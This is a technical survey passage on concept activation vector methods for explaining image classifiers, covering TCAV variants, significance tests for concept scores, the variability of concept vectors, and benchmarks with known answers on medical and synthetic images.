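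### A matrix for more than two classes

With ten classes, a concept can raise the score for the correct digit and also raise the scores for wrong ones. Graziani and colleagues therefore compute Br for every combination of an output and a true class. For images of class *k* and the raw score of class *m*, the entry is

Br(m, k) = R² × (mean of S for output m over images of class k) / (standard deviation of the same values)

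The entries form a square matrix B, with one row for each output and one column for each true class. The diagonal shows how the concept affects the correct output, and the other entries show how it affects the wrong ones.

Graziani and colleagues computed the matrix for eccentricity on the ten MNIST digits and compared it with the network's actual errors. They report that a vertically stretched three is more likely to be mistaken for a nine, a seven or a five. A developer could use this to reduce the network's reliance on eccentricity for that digit. However, the test set had 30 samples. If that is the total for all ten digits, each column depends on about three images, too few for a reliable standard deviation.

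A positive entry off the diagonal also doesn't necessarily mean there is a risk of error. If stretching a three raises the raw score for nine by 1 and the raw score for three by 2, the classifier becomes more confident in the right answer. The risk depends on the difference between the two changes, which can't be calculated from Br alone because Br divides each mean by a different standard deviation. To study errors, it would be safer to compute the sensitivity of the difference between the two class scores.

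### Comparing scores across layers

The size of a sensitivity also depends on how many numbers the layer contains. In a layer with *d* numbers, the sensitivity along a random direction is typically about the gradient's length divided by the square root of *d*, which is 2.2% of that length for 2,048 numbers and 0.1% for a million. A sensitivity of 1% of the gradient's length would be unremarkable in the smaller layer but ten times the typical random value in the larger one.

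Yeche and colleagues designed UBS for this problem. They wanted to explain deep networks in terms of radiomic features, and found that TCAV's metrics adapted poorly to high-dimensional layers. UBS is a score for regression concept vectors that scales better with the number of dimensions, so an analyst can compare a feature's influence in different layers. TCAV and Br don't correct for the number of dimensions. UBS was built for medical scans, but the problem is the same for photographs, where a network's early layers can contain hundreds of thousands of numbers.

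### Taking a step instead of a slope

TCAV, Br and the sensitivities behind them all use the slope at a single point. If the output curves sharply nearby, the slope is a poor guide to what a noticeable change in the concept would do. Pfau and colleagues address this in RCAV by moving the activations a set distance α along the concept vector and running the later layers again:

s = p(a + αv) − p(a)

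Here *p* is the probability of the class. The result is an actual change in the output, so it includes the effect of any curvature in the later layers. For a whole class, RCAV reports the share of images for which *s* is zero or more, minus 0.5. Scores run from −0.5 to 0.5, and a score of zero means that increases and decreases are balanced. As with TCAV, the class score ignores how large the change is for each image.

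| Score | Sign | Size | Spread across images | Curvature in later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, one image | Kept | Kept | Not applicable | Discarded |
| TCAV, one class | Kept as a share | Discarded | Signs only | Discarded |
| Br, one class | Sign of the mean | Only relative to the spread | Kept | Discarded |
| RCAV, one image | Kept | Kept | Not applicable | Kept |
| RCAV, one class | Kept as a share | Discarded | Signs only | Affects signs only |

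The analyst has to choose α. Pfau and colleagues used 10 in their main experiments, and suggest a value that changes the probability by between 0.001 and 0.1. On the lymph-node slides with altered contrast, they tried four lengths:

| Step length α | Average change in probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

Up to a step length of 10, the average change grows in proportion to the step, as it would if the network were linear. It departs from this pattern only at a length of 100. Pfau and colleagues attribute RCAV's advantage over TCAV to its handling of non-linearity, but RCAV still ranked 81% of image pairs correctly with a step of 0.1, compared with 94% at 10. Part of the advantage probably comes from other differences between the methods, such as RCAV's use of probabilities.

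RCAV scores, like TCAV scores, become more extreme in later layers of a network. If everything after the chosen layer is linear, a step along *v* changes the raw class score by the same amount for every image. The sign of the change is then the same for all images, so the RCAV score must be 0.5 or −0.5 (0 or 1 for TCAV). The absolute score also rose steadily towards the output in experiments by Pfau and colleagues. A higher score in a later layer is therefore not evidence that the concept matters more there. Pfau and colleagues recommend testing several layers and checking that the sign stays the same, as it did for six of the seven concepts they tested on ImageNet.

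### Concepts that don't follow a straight line

RCAV still assumes that one direction represents the concept for every image. Pfau and colleagues tested this by comparing each image's activations with those of its altered copy, then finding the single direction that best reproduced all the differences. No concept vector can do better than this direction, which by their measure accounted for 37% to 84% of the contrast change on lymph-node slides, depending on the layer, and 24% to 44% of the texture change on clothing.

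Crabbé and van der Schaar, in *Concept Activation Regions*, drop the assumption by letting a concept's examples form several separate clusters. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, replace the fixed direction with one that can differ from image to image. They copy the classifier, fine-tune the copy to predict the concept, and treat its output as a function *c(a)*. The concept gradient is

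CG = (∇c · ∇h) / (length of ∇c)²

The formula comes from the chain rule. If a small change in one activation raises the class score by 6 and the concept by 2 per unit of activation, the class score rises by 3 per unit of the concept. With many activations, many different changes would raise the concept by one unit, and the formula uses the smallest one.

When *c* is linear, the concept gradient has the same sign as the ordinary sensitivity but a more useful unit. An RCV has length one, so its sensitivity is the change in output per unit of distance in activation space. Dividing that sensitivity by the length of the original regression vector would give the change in output per unit of the concept, such as one pixel of nucleus area. The choice of unit can change how concepts rank. In a small example by Bai and colleagues, one concept has a tenth of the influence of another, but the layer stores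 the weaker concept on a scale a hundred times smaller. The ordinary sensitivities are 10 for the weaker concept and 1 for the stronger, while the concept gradients are correctly 0.1 and 1.

Bai and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic problem in which the concepts were sine waves of the inputs. The mean squared error of the estimated importance was 0.0036 for concept gradients and at least 0.035 for concept vectors in any of three layers. They then turned to CUB, the bird photographs, with 112 attributes as concepts. For each photograph, they ranked the attributes by importance and counted how many of the bird's labelled attributes were in the top 30:

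| Classifier | TCAV-style sensitivity | Concept gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 73% | 98% |
| ResNet-50 | 61% | 98% |
| VGG16 | 72% | 98% |

A random ranking would find about 27%. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the paper's introduction puts the gap between the best scores at only 6%. The test also rewards a method for ranking highly the attributes that the bird has, whether or not the classifier uses them to identify the species. If a classifier recognised cardinals by colour alone, the method should give bill shape a low importance, but the test would count this as an error.

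Bai and colleagues also found that different ways of scaling the gradients barely changed the CUB scores, so the unit problem may be rare in trained networks. When they computed all 112 concepts jointly to account for correlations between them, the share found fell from 98% to 31%. If attributes overlap, a joint calculation can assign most of the credit for a shared effect to one of them. The method's drawback is the extra fine-tuning, which needs many images with concept labels.

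### Averaging the slope along a path

A slope can also mislead when the output has levelled off. Suppose a class probability depends on one quantity *z* through the usual S-shaped curve, and stripes raise *z* from 0 to 5. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.993, but the slope at 5 is only 0.007. A sensitivity computed there would make the stripes look unimportant.

Integrated gradients is an established remedy for pixel-based explanations, and Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020), in *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis*, include it among the common methods in their field. It averages the gradient along a straight path from an uninformative baseline, such as a black image, to the real one. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, apply the idea to concept vectors. If *a′* is the baseline's activations, their integrated conceptual sensitivity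 (ICS) is

ICS = [(a − a′) · v] × (average of v · ∇h along the path from a′ to a)

In the example, the average slope is 0.0987 and the distance is 5, so the score is 0.493, which equals the rise in probability. For a class, Schrouff and colleagues average the ICS values, so the class score reflects their size.

ICS measures something slightly different from TCAV. Because *v* appears twice in the formula, reversing the concept vector leaves the score unchanged as long as the baseline is fixed. A positive score means that the amount of the concept in this image, compared with the baseline, raised the model's output for the class, so the choice of baseline matters. Schrouff and colleagues propose several options, including subtracting a set amount λ of the concept from the image's own activations. The path then runs along *v*, and the formula reduces to *h(a) − h(a − λv)*. This is nearly the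 same calculation as RCAV, except that RCAV adds some of the concept instead of removing it.

They first tested ICS on noisy images of red or green bars, using a network that distinguished vertical from horizontal bars with no errors on the test images. Colour was irrelevant to the task, but the network still encoded it. The sensitivities to colour were small but mostly had the same sign within each layer, and colour was significant in two of three layers under TCAV's standard procedure. ICS was close to 0 for colour, about 0.5 for orientation on vertical bars and about −0.5 for orientation on horizontal bars.

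Schrouff and colleagues saw the same pattern in composite images of everyday objects pasted onto unrelated scenes. When they repeatedly relearned the vector for an irrelevant concept, its TCAV score tended to jump between 0 and 1, while its ICS stayed near 0. However, ICS needs good concept vectors, and in wide layers with few concept images it could fall below 0.1% even for relevant concepts. Creating more examples by flipping the concept images and varying their colours helped in most layers.

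Schrouff and colleagues examined the ImageNet class "basketball" in the image classifier EfficientNet-B3. Ball, hoop, floor and jersey all had TCAV scores of 1, while people's perceived gender and race scored 0.85 and 0.91. ICS ranked the ball highest, followed by the hoop, and its scores for gender and race were indistinguishable from those of vectors trained on shuffled labels. As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the classifier is unbiased. The linear classifier behind the race vector was also only 75% accurate, compared with about 99% for the game-related concepts, so a weak vector could explain part of the low score.

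They also tested whether the scores help people. Seventy-eight machine-learning researchers and practitioners predicted whether a classifier would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Participants with only basic information about the model were right 69% of the time, compared with 65% for those who also saw concept scores for the class and 82% for those who saw scores for each picture as well. The benefit came mainly from pictures that the classifier labelled correctly. On its mistakes, the improvement from 68% to 74% was not statistically significant.

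### Replacing the sign count

Averaging the sizes of sensitivities avoids TCAV's all-or-nothing count but gives up its easy-to-read scale from 0 to 1. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) keeps that scale but changes how sensitivities are counted, because a concept vector learned from a limited number of images is uncertain, and so is every sensitivity computed from it. If the true sensitivity is zero, the estimate will fall slightly above or below zero by chance, and TCAV will count it as fully positive or negative. More concept images bring the estimate closer to zero but don't make its sign more predictable.

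α-TCAV gives each image a partial vote. If τ is the standard error of the image's sensitivity, the class score is

α-TCAV = average of Φ(κS / τ) over the images in the class

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The analyst chooses κ, which sets how sharply the vote changes with the sensitivity. Very large values reproduce ordinary TCAV. With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior expectation about its sign. The standard error comes from how much the activations vary within the concept and non-concept images, divided by the number of images in each group, and from the gradient for the image being scored.

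If τ is 0.05 for every image, each concept A sensitivity of 0.01 gives a vote of 0.58 instead of 1, and a sensitivity of −0.50 gives a vote of almost 0. Concept A's score falls from 0.8 to 0.46, close to neutral. Concept B stays at 1.0 because all its sensitivities are at least eight standard errors above zero.

Researchers have usually stabilised TCAV by splitting the concept images into batches, learning a vector from each, and averaging the scores. Schnoor and colleagues show that this wastes data, since training each vector on fewer images makes it noisier and pulls the average towards 0.5. With *s* batches, setting κ to 1/√(*s* − 1) gives the same expected score from a single vector trained on all the images. Under their assumptions, the variance of this score is never higher than that of the averaged score, and for a neutral concept it is about a third lower.

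The experiment used CUB and a ResNet-18 network, with ten attributes, ten species and between 40 and 400 images per vector. The images were resampled 250 times for each setting. Scores from ordinary TCAV varied most between samples, and those from the version of α-TCAV matched to five batches varied least. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so the method mainly affects how much confidence a borderline score deserves.

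Schnoor and colleagues also compared the scores with two versions of the "true" direction for each attribute. One compared all birds with the attribute to all birds without it. The other compared birds within the same species before averaging, so that the direction would not just reflect which species tend to have the attribute. The two directions often gave quite different scores. For some versions of α-TCAV, the error against the species-balanced direction grew slightly with more images, because the estimates converged on a direction that partly reflected species.

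## Testing whether a concept score is more than chance

Every direction in activation space has a TCAV score, including directions that don't correspond to any concept. If an analyst labels fifty random photographs "concept" and fifty other random photographs "not concept", a linear classifier will usually still find a boundary between them, and the resulting vector will have a TCAV score.

A randomly chosen direction can get a high TCAV score. Images of one class often have similar gradients, because the same later layers compute the same class output for all of them. Suppose three zebra photographs have gradients (3, 1), (3, −1) and (4, 0), and the random direction is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivities are 2.6, 1.0 and 2.4, all positive, so the TCAV score is 1. The opposite direction scores 0. The average over many random directions is 0.5, since each direction is as likely as its opposite,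 but a single random direction can score anywhere from 0 to 1.

### Repeated runs and the t-test

Kim and colleagues proposed a safeguard in the original TCAV paper. The analyst keeps the concept images, draws a fresh batch of random images, learns a new vector and computes a new TCAV score, typically 500 times. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the mean score differs from 0.5, the null value:

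t = (mean score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs)

The p-value is the probability of getting a mean at least this far from 0.5 if the true mean were 0.5, and it is small when t is far from zero. In their experiments, the test removed the concept "dotted", even though it had scored high for "zebra" in one layer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2014.

Testing many concepts also raises the chance of a false positive. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64% even if none of the concepts matters. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. Kim and colleagues divided by two, but an analyst who tests several concepts in several layers should divide by the number of concept-and-layer pairs.

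The t-test has two weaknesses that correction can't fix. First, the result depends on how many runs the analyst chooses to do. If the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the p-value is about 0.42 after 30 runs and below 0.001 after 500. Second, every run reuses the same concept images. Even if these were fifty arbitrary photographs, the vectors from all 500 runs would tend to point towards those fifty, and their scores could agree closely. The t-test shows that a score is repeatable, but the analyst needs to know how often a meaningless concept would score as high.

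### Shuffling the concept labels

Pfau and colleagues raised a related objection when they introduced RCAV. They found that the scores of meaningless vectors don't follow a normal distribution, and that TCAV's t-test underestimates how widely these scores vary. Their replacement is a permutation test, which builds the comparison from the concept images themselves:

1. Learn the concept vector from the correctly labelled images and compute its class score.
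2. Shuffle the labels, so that the images now labelled "striped" are a random mix of striped, dotted and zigzag ones.
3. Refit the vector to the shuffled labels and compute the class score again.
4. Repeat the shuffling, 500 times in their experiments. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores at least as far from neutral as the real one.

If 12 of the 500 shuffled vectors score as well as the real vector, the p-value is 0.024. The procedure assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, and extra shuffles make the p-value more precise but don't push it towards zero. The program can stop as soon as enough shuffled scores have matched the real one to rule out significance. This made the test about four times faster than TCAV's on average.

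### False alarms on ImageNet

Pfau and colleagues counted false alarms using negative controls, which pair a class with concepts that should not matter to it. They tested colours on the class "apron" and textures on "great white shark", both in GoogLeNet, and treated every significant result as a false alarm.

| Negative control | TCAV with t-test, before and after correction | RCAV with permutation test, before correction | RCAV with permutation test, after correction |
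|---|---|---|---|
| Colour for "apron" | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Texture for "great white shark" | 100% | 13% | 0% |

The t-test result is damaging for TCAV, because a test that passes everything can't screen out chance scores. The permutation figures rest on very few cases. Testing four colours in five layers would make 20 tests, and testing three textures would make 15, so the 5% and 13% probably represent one and two false alarms respectively. Two or more false alarms would occur about 17% of the time in 15 independent tests at the 5% level, so the 13% doesn't suggest a fault in the permutation test.

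Pfau and colleagues also combined each test with each score, using the shark control without correction:

| Test | False alarms with RCAV's score | False alarms with TCAV's score |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Comparison with random vectors | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Changing the test helps more than changing the score, but neither is enough alone. If texture is irrelevant to sharks, a permutation test should give roughly 5%, so the 60% is puzzling. One explanation is that shuffling removes every difference between the groups of images, so a vector can score higher than the shuffled ones because of something that accompanies the texture. Another is that some of the alarms are correct, since great white sharks are smooth and plain, and bold stripes might well lower the classifier's score for them.

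Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that GoogLeNet's true sensitivity to either control is unknown. They considered using an untrained network, where the true sensitivity is known, but concept vectors are often less accurate in untrained networks, so a low false-alarm rate there might not carry over to trained ones. The evidence therefore comes from two control pairs on one old network. It is enough to reject the t-test as a filter, but not to reliably estimate the permutation test's error rate on other photographs or on medical images.

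A strict test can also miss real effects. When Pfau and colleagues repeated two of the original TCAV experiments, every result passed the t-test, but some concepts failed the permutation test in some layers. It is unknown whether those concepts should have failed, because there is no independent measure of, for example, how much GoogLeNet relies on zigzags to recognise zebras.

### The cost of correcting for many tests

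With 20 concept-and-layer pairs and an overall error rate of 5%, each pair needs a p-value below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The usual convention counts the real labelling as one of the arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value from *n* shuffles is 1/(*n* + 1). A p-value below 0.0025 therefore requires at least 400 shuffles (1/401 ≈ 0.00249). Even with 500, the real score must exceed every shuffled score, because just one shuffled score that equals or exceeds it raises the p-value to 2/501, or about 0.004. Pfau and colleagues' formula leaves out the real labelling and can return a p-value of exactly zero, which overstates the evidence from 500 shuffles.

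The number of refitted vectors grows with the square of the number of pairs, because each additional pair requires its own shuffles and also raises the number required for every other pair. Testing 20 pairs takes 8,000 refitted vectors, and testing 100 pairs takes 200,000.

Testing groups of units first can make the correction less strict. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) demonstrates this on networks that read DNA sequences. The method arranges a layer's units in a tree of similar groups and tests a smaller group only if the larger one containing it has passed. In a layer of 512 units, the p-value for a group of 64 is multiplied by 8, while a single unit's is multiplied by 512. The procedure still limits the chance of any false positive within the tree, but it tests units rather than concept vectors.

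*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the concepts reported as important. Its test works like a series of bets against the claim that a concept and the model's output are independent. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. With 20 concepts, the required wealth falls from 400 for the first discovery to 200 for the second and about 133 for the third.

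They applied the method to vision-language models on animal photographs, CUB and Imagenette. It measures whether the output and the concept vary together across images, which is different from conceptual sensitivity. "Stick" could pass the test for the class "dog" because dogs often carry sticks. A stricter version tests whether the concept adds any information once the other concepts are known, and "stick" might fail this test once "tail" and "paws" are known. The choice of settings mattered a great deal on synthetic data, where one variant of the stricter test never detected the dependence, however strong it was.

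Teneggi and Sulam also point out that p-values don't measure the size of an effect. A concept with a p-value of 0.001 can matter less to the output than one with a p-value of 0.01. They rank concepts by how quickly the bettor's wealth reaches the threshold, but leave guarantees about that speed to future work.

### Stable vectors, unstable scores

Even a real effect can be hard to measure consistently, because each run draws different random images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied runs that use the same concept images but a new set of *N* random images each time. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a logistic-regression CAV falls in proportion to 1/*N*. The sensitivity of any single image is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so its variance falls at the same rate.

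The TCAV score may not stabilize in the same way as *N* grows, because the sign of an image's sensitivity stays unpredictable if the true sensitivity is zero. If a class has many such images, its score varies however large *N* is.

Wenkmann and Garreau checked the theory on photographs, a table of census data, film reviews and models that combine images with text. They varied *N* from 10 to 300, learned 50 vectors at each value and repeated the whole procedure ten times. For the photographs they used striped, zigzag and dotted textures, mainly in ResNet-50. They then fitted curves to the variances, and those for one of its earlier layers give the following values:

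| Method | Vector variance, *N* = 10 | Vector variance, *N* = 300 | TCAV score variance, *N* = 10 | TCAV score variance, *N* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.035 | 0.0046 | 0.0005 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.0053 | 0.0015 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.0048 | 0.0031 |

Under a strict 1/*N* law, the variance would fall by a factor of 30. It falls by a factor of 21 with the difference of means, about 7 with logistic regression, and only 1.6 with the support vector machine. Part of the remaining variance may come from random steps in training the classifier, which adding images doesn't remove. The small reduction with the support vector machine matters in practice because the original TCAV code uses that classifier by default.

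The score variances also level off, but at a low value in this layer. Even the support vector machine's variance of 0.0031 corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.06, which would rarely turn a high score into a neutral one. Scores varied much more in a small network that predicted income from census data. In one of its layers, the standard deviation for the concept "female" with a support vector machine levelled off at about 0.27, enough to move a score from 0.5 to 0.77.

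For an analyst with a fixed budget who needs a stable vector, for example to remove a bias from a network, they recommend using the difference of means with as many random images as possible in a single run. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the images among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. When they tested this by dividing 2,000 random images into more and more subsets, the variance of the average kept falling.

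Schnoor and colleagues assume a switch to α-TCAV when they advise against splitting the images. With an ordinary TCAV score, averaging is still the sensible choice.

A perfectly stable vector can still track the wrong thing, because these experiments measure only how much the result changes when the random images change. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues inspected the images that their "car" classifier had wrongly accepted, roads and buildings stood out. A highly significant score for such a vector could therefore reflect streets rather than cars.

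### Disagreement between layers

A concept can also score high in one layer and low in the next, so the analyst must decide which layer to rely on. *E-TCAV* proposes using the penultimate layer, just before the class scores, as a stand-in for the few layers before it. In many networks, the sensitivity there is *w · v* for every image, where *w* holds the weights for the class, so a single dot product replaces a gradient calculation for each image. Measured running time fell by 13% to 32%.

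The substitution is only safe if earlier layers give similar scores. *E-TCAV* measures agreement as 1 minus the average absolute difference between two layers' TCAV scores. The experiments covered five datasets (celebrity faces, skin lesions, synthetic shapes, ImageNet and online comments) and four architectures, three for images and one for text. Agreement was mostly above 0.75 in the last few layers, but it varied with the images and the method. In ResNet-50, the results for skin lesions and ImageNet were:

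| Layers before the penultimate one | Skin lesions, difference of means | Skin lesions, support vector machine | ImageNet, difference of means | ImageNet, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Because the penultimate score for a single vector is always 0 or 1, a layer with neutral scores of 0.5 would have an agreement of 0.5. A value of 0.24 is worse than no information because it means the earlier layer mostly gives the opposite result. With the difference of means, the shortcut works well for this network on skin lesions but fails on photographs only two layers back. *E-TCAV* recommends a support vector machine for ImageNet, which helps, but not enough to make the shortcut work in the earliest layers.

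The tests differed in more than whether the images were medical or natural. The skin network had two classes and the ImageNet network had 1,000, and the ImageNet test used only one concept, stripes, with several animal classes. In DenseNet-121, another photograph classifier, agreement was higher on ImageNet than on skin lesions in four of the five layers.

*E-TCAV* also reports that the difference of means gives smaller standard deviations and p-values than a support vector machine in most cases. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the average standard deviation fell from 0.134 to 0.047. This fits Wenkmann and Garreau's results, but a small p-value means little in the penultimate layer. If the sign is the same in every run, the standard deviation is zero and the result looks like overwhelming evidence in a t-test. A permutation test on the same scores instead always gives a p-value of 1, because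 every shuffled vector is equally extreme. A better test for this layer would shuffle the labels and compare the size of *w · v*, with all vectors scaled to length one.

### What to ask of a reported score

A TCAV score of 0.9 marked "significant" can mean very little, and a reader can usually find out how much from a few details of the method:

- What did the analyst compare the score with? Shuffled labels are a more demanding comparison than a fixed value of 0.5, and a negative control on the same network is better still.
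- How many concepts, classes and layers did the analyst try, including the ones missing from the paper? The correction should cover all of them.
- Did the concept images change between runs, or only the random ones? Brown and Kvinge (2023), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that small changes to the concept images, even plain random noise, can alter TCAV results. Readers need access to those images to check a surprising score.
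- Does the sign hold in several layers, at least one of them early enough that scores between 0 and 1 are possible?
- How large is the effect? A change in the class probability answers this, and neither a TCAV score nor a p-value does.

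## Checking concept scores against known answers

A permutation test can show that a concept score is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that the score is right. Checking whether it is right requires a case with a known answer. Ordinary photographs don't provide one, because a model may rely on features that no person would expect, so nobody can determine the correct explanation just by looking at the picture. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) makes this point about saliency maps.

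Counterfactual benchmarks establish the known answer by experiment. The researcher alters one property of an image, leaves the rest alone, runs both versions through the classifier and records the change in the output. A concept score computed from the original image should predict that change. For example, if a small increase in contrast raises the tumour probability by 0.04 for slide A and by 0.01 for slide B, a good score for contrast should be higher for A.

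The caption experiment by Kim and colleagues was an early way of checking concept scores against known answers. It was coarser because accuracy on caption-free pictures gives one approximate answer per network instead of an exact answer per image.

In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) used images in which they could switch one concept while keeping everything else the same. Some images showed a single bar, and the classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The concept was the bar's colour, red or green. Others were photographs of bathrooms and showers, and the concept was a cut-out object pasted into some of them at a fixed place. The true effect of a concept is the average change in the class probability when it is switched.

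| Images | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Scenes | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Scenes | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Scenes | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Scenes | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overstates the importance of concepts that are correlated with the class. The two columns are on different scales, however, because a TCAV score is a share of images, not a change in probability. Within each set of images, TCAV ranks the networks almost correctly, but it can't separate a moderate effect from a large one, or a negligible effect from a real one. The score of 0.76 where the true effect is zero may come from tiny sensitivities that happen to be mostly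 positive, which TCAV counts the same as large ones.

### One method on clothing and on lymph nodes

These tests compare whole networks. Pfau and colleagues instead tested whether a score is right for a single image, using the same test on a medical and a non-medical dataset. This is the closest this literature comes to a direct comparison of the two domains. The researchers also wanted more realistic edits than pasting in objects, which can leave a backpack floating in a bamboo forest.

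To create Textured Fashion-MNIST, researchers replaced the surface of each item of clothing with a texture from an image search. In the training set, T-shirts had spirals, other shirts had zigzags, and the remaining classes had dots or stripes, so the network could use texture as a shortcut. On held-out images, they blended one texture into another. For example, they might shift a T-shirt's spirals 10% of the way towards zigzags and record how much the network's probability for the T-shirt class changed.

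In the medical dataset, biased CAMELYON16, the contrast of cancerous tissue was raised and healthy tissue was left unchanged, to imitate a difference between scanners that happens to coincide with the diagnosis. The test edit changed the contrast by 3%, which is almost invisible.

Both tests used Inception V3 and concept vectors learned by logistic regression from 100 to 300 images per concept. Pfau and colleagues compared TCAV's sensitivities with those of RCAV, their own method, which takes a step along the concept vector instead of using the slope. They report three measures:

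- **Pairs in the right order.** This is the share of image pairs in which the image with the higher score also had the larger true change.
- **AUROC.** Pfau and colleagues labelled the quarter of images with the highest true sensitivity as "sensitive". AUROC is the probability that a random sensitive image scores higher than a random image from the rest.
- **Precision-recall area.** This is high when the top-scoring images are nearly all sensitive ones. Random scores give about 0.25, because a quarter of the images are sensitive.

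| Measure | Chance | Clothing, RCAV | Clothing, TCAV | Slides, RCAV | Slides, TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 50% | 64% | 53% | 92% | 45% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Precision-recall area | about 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.27 |

RCAV clearly outperforms TCAV on both datasets, and its lead is much larger on slides than on clothing. But the slide figures come from an early layer, where TCAV did worst. The table gives results for four layers, from early to late. Its last two columns show the largest share of the true change in activations that a single direction could reproduce, which limits any method based on one concept vector.

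| Layer | Slides, pairs right with RCAV | Slides, pairs right with TCAV | Best single direction, slides | Best single direction, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b | 92% | 45% | 50% | 24% |
| Mixed 5c | 89% | 68% | 37% | 40% |
| Mixed 6d | 83% | 69% | 80% | 40% |
| Mixed 7b | 91% | 70% | 84% | 44% |

In the three later layers, TCAV ordered more slide pairs correctly than RCAV did on clothing. TCAV's explanations of single images are no better than random only in the early layer, though Pfau and colleagues do not limit their claim to that layer.

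The choice of layer mattered even more for clothing images. RCAV worked best in layers Mixed 6a and 6b and gave null results in the others. An analyst without altered copies of the images can't tell which layers to trust, so 64% is probably optimistic for everyday use.

### Why the slides may be easier

Pfau and colleagues attribute the gap to how uniformly the network encodes each concept. A contrast change applies the same operation to every pixel, but the effect of blending two textures depends on the garment's shape and original pattern, so the activations of different images move in different directions. The table supports this explanation in most layers but not in Mixed 5c. In that layer, a single direction reproduces slightly more of the change on clothing than on slides, yet RCAV ordered 89% of slide pairs correctly and found nothing reliable on clothing.

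Part of RCAV's success on slides may have little to do with contrast. In a two-class network, probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely change, so any direction that pushes every slide equally towards "tumour" would put the slides in nearly the right order. Pfau and colleagues report that RCAV's correlation with the true changes passed a permutation test at the 5% level, but a p-value doesn't show how many pairs a typical shuffled vector would order correctly.

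The two tests also differed in the number of classes, the size of the edit and the training, so the 28-point gap is even harder to attribute to the kind of image. Only the clothing network was trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images. A cleaner comparison would apply the same 3% contrast change to clothing pictures.

### Elements, a dataset with built-in answers

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) obtains known answers from the design of the classes instead of from edits. Each image in its synthetic dataset, Elements, shows four simple objects. In the standard version, each object has one of six colours, one of five shapes and one of three textures, and its size, brightness and position also vary. Every combination of two or three concepts has its own class, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", and an image can belong to several classes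 at once.

A network can't do well on all these classes without using the concepts properly. It has to use shape, for instance, to separate "solid red squares" from "solid red circles". Their small convolutional network reached 99.98% accuracy on held-out images, so they could treat the class definitions as a description of what the network had learned.

*FunnyNodules* (2025) is a medical counterpart that uses abstract shapes resembling lung nodules. A fixed rule determines each diagnosis from attributes such as roundness and margin sharpness, but a network may learn to predict the diagnosis without following that rule. For example, if round nodules always had sharp margins, the network could rely on either attribute.

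Nicolson and colleagues found that a concept can have opposite effects in neighbouring layers. For the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score for the shape "cross" should be negative, because a cross is not a square. The score was positive in one layer and negative in the next, although the concept classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer they used.

To measure how common this is, they gave each pair of concept and class a consistency score. It is 1 if the TCAV scores from all layers fall on the same side of the neutral value and 0 if they split evenly. With four layers, a three-to-one split scores 0.5.

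| Images | Average consistency | Scores of 0.5 or less | Scores of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements | 0.84 | 23% | 5.5% |
| ImageNet, 6 classes and 16 concepts | 0.87 | 14% | 2.1% |

Disagreement was thus no worse on photographs than on drawn shapes, at least for this small selection and one network, ResNet-50. Some disagreement is unavoidable because many layers end by replacing negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 then raises the result by 1, while adding 1 to an activation of −3 changes nothing. Adding the same vector in an early layer therefore has different effects on different images, so no single vector in a later layer can match it for all of them.

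**Entanglement.** A concept vector can also encode a second concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of a simpler Elements dataset. In the first, red and triangle were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, every triangle was red and every red object was a triangle. The cosine similarity between the red and triangle vectors rose with each version, and in the third they were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

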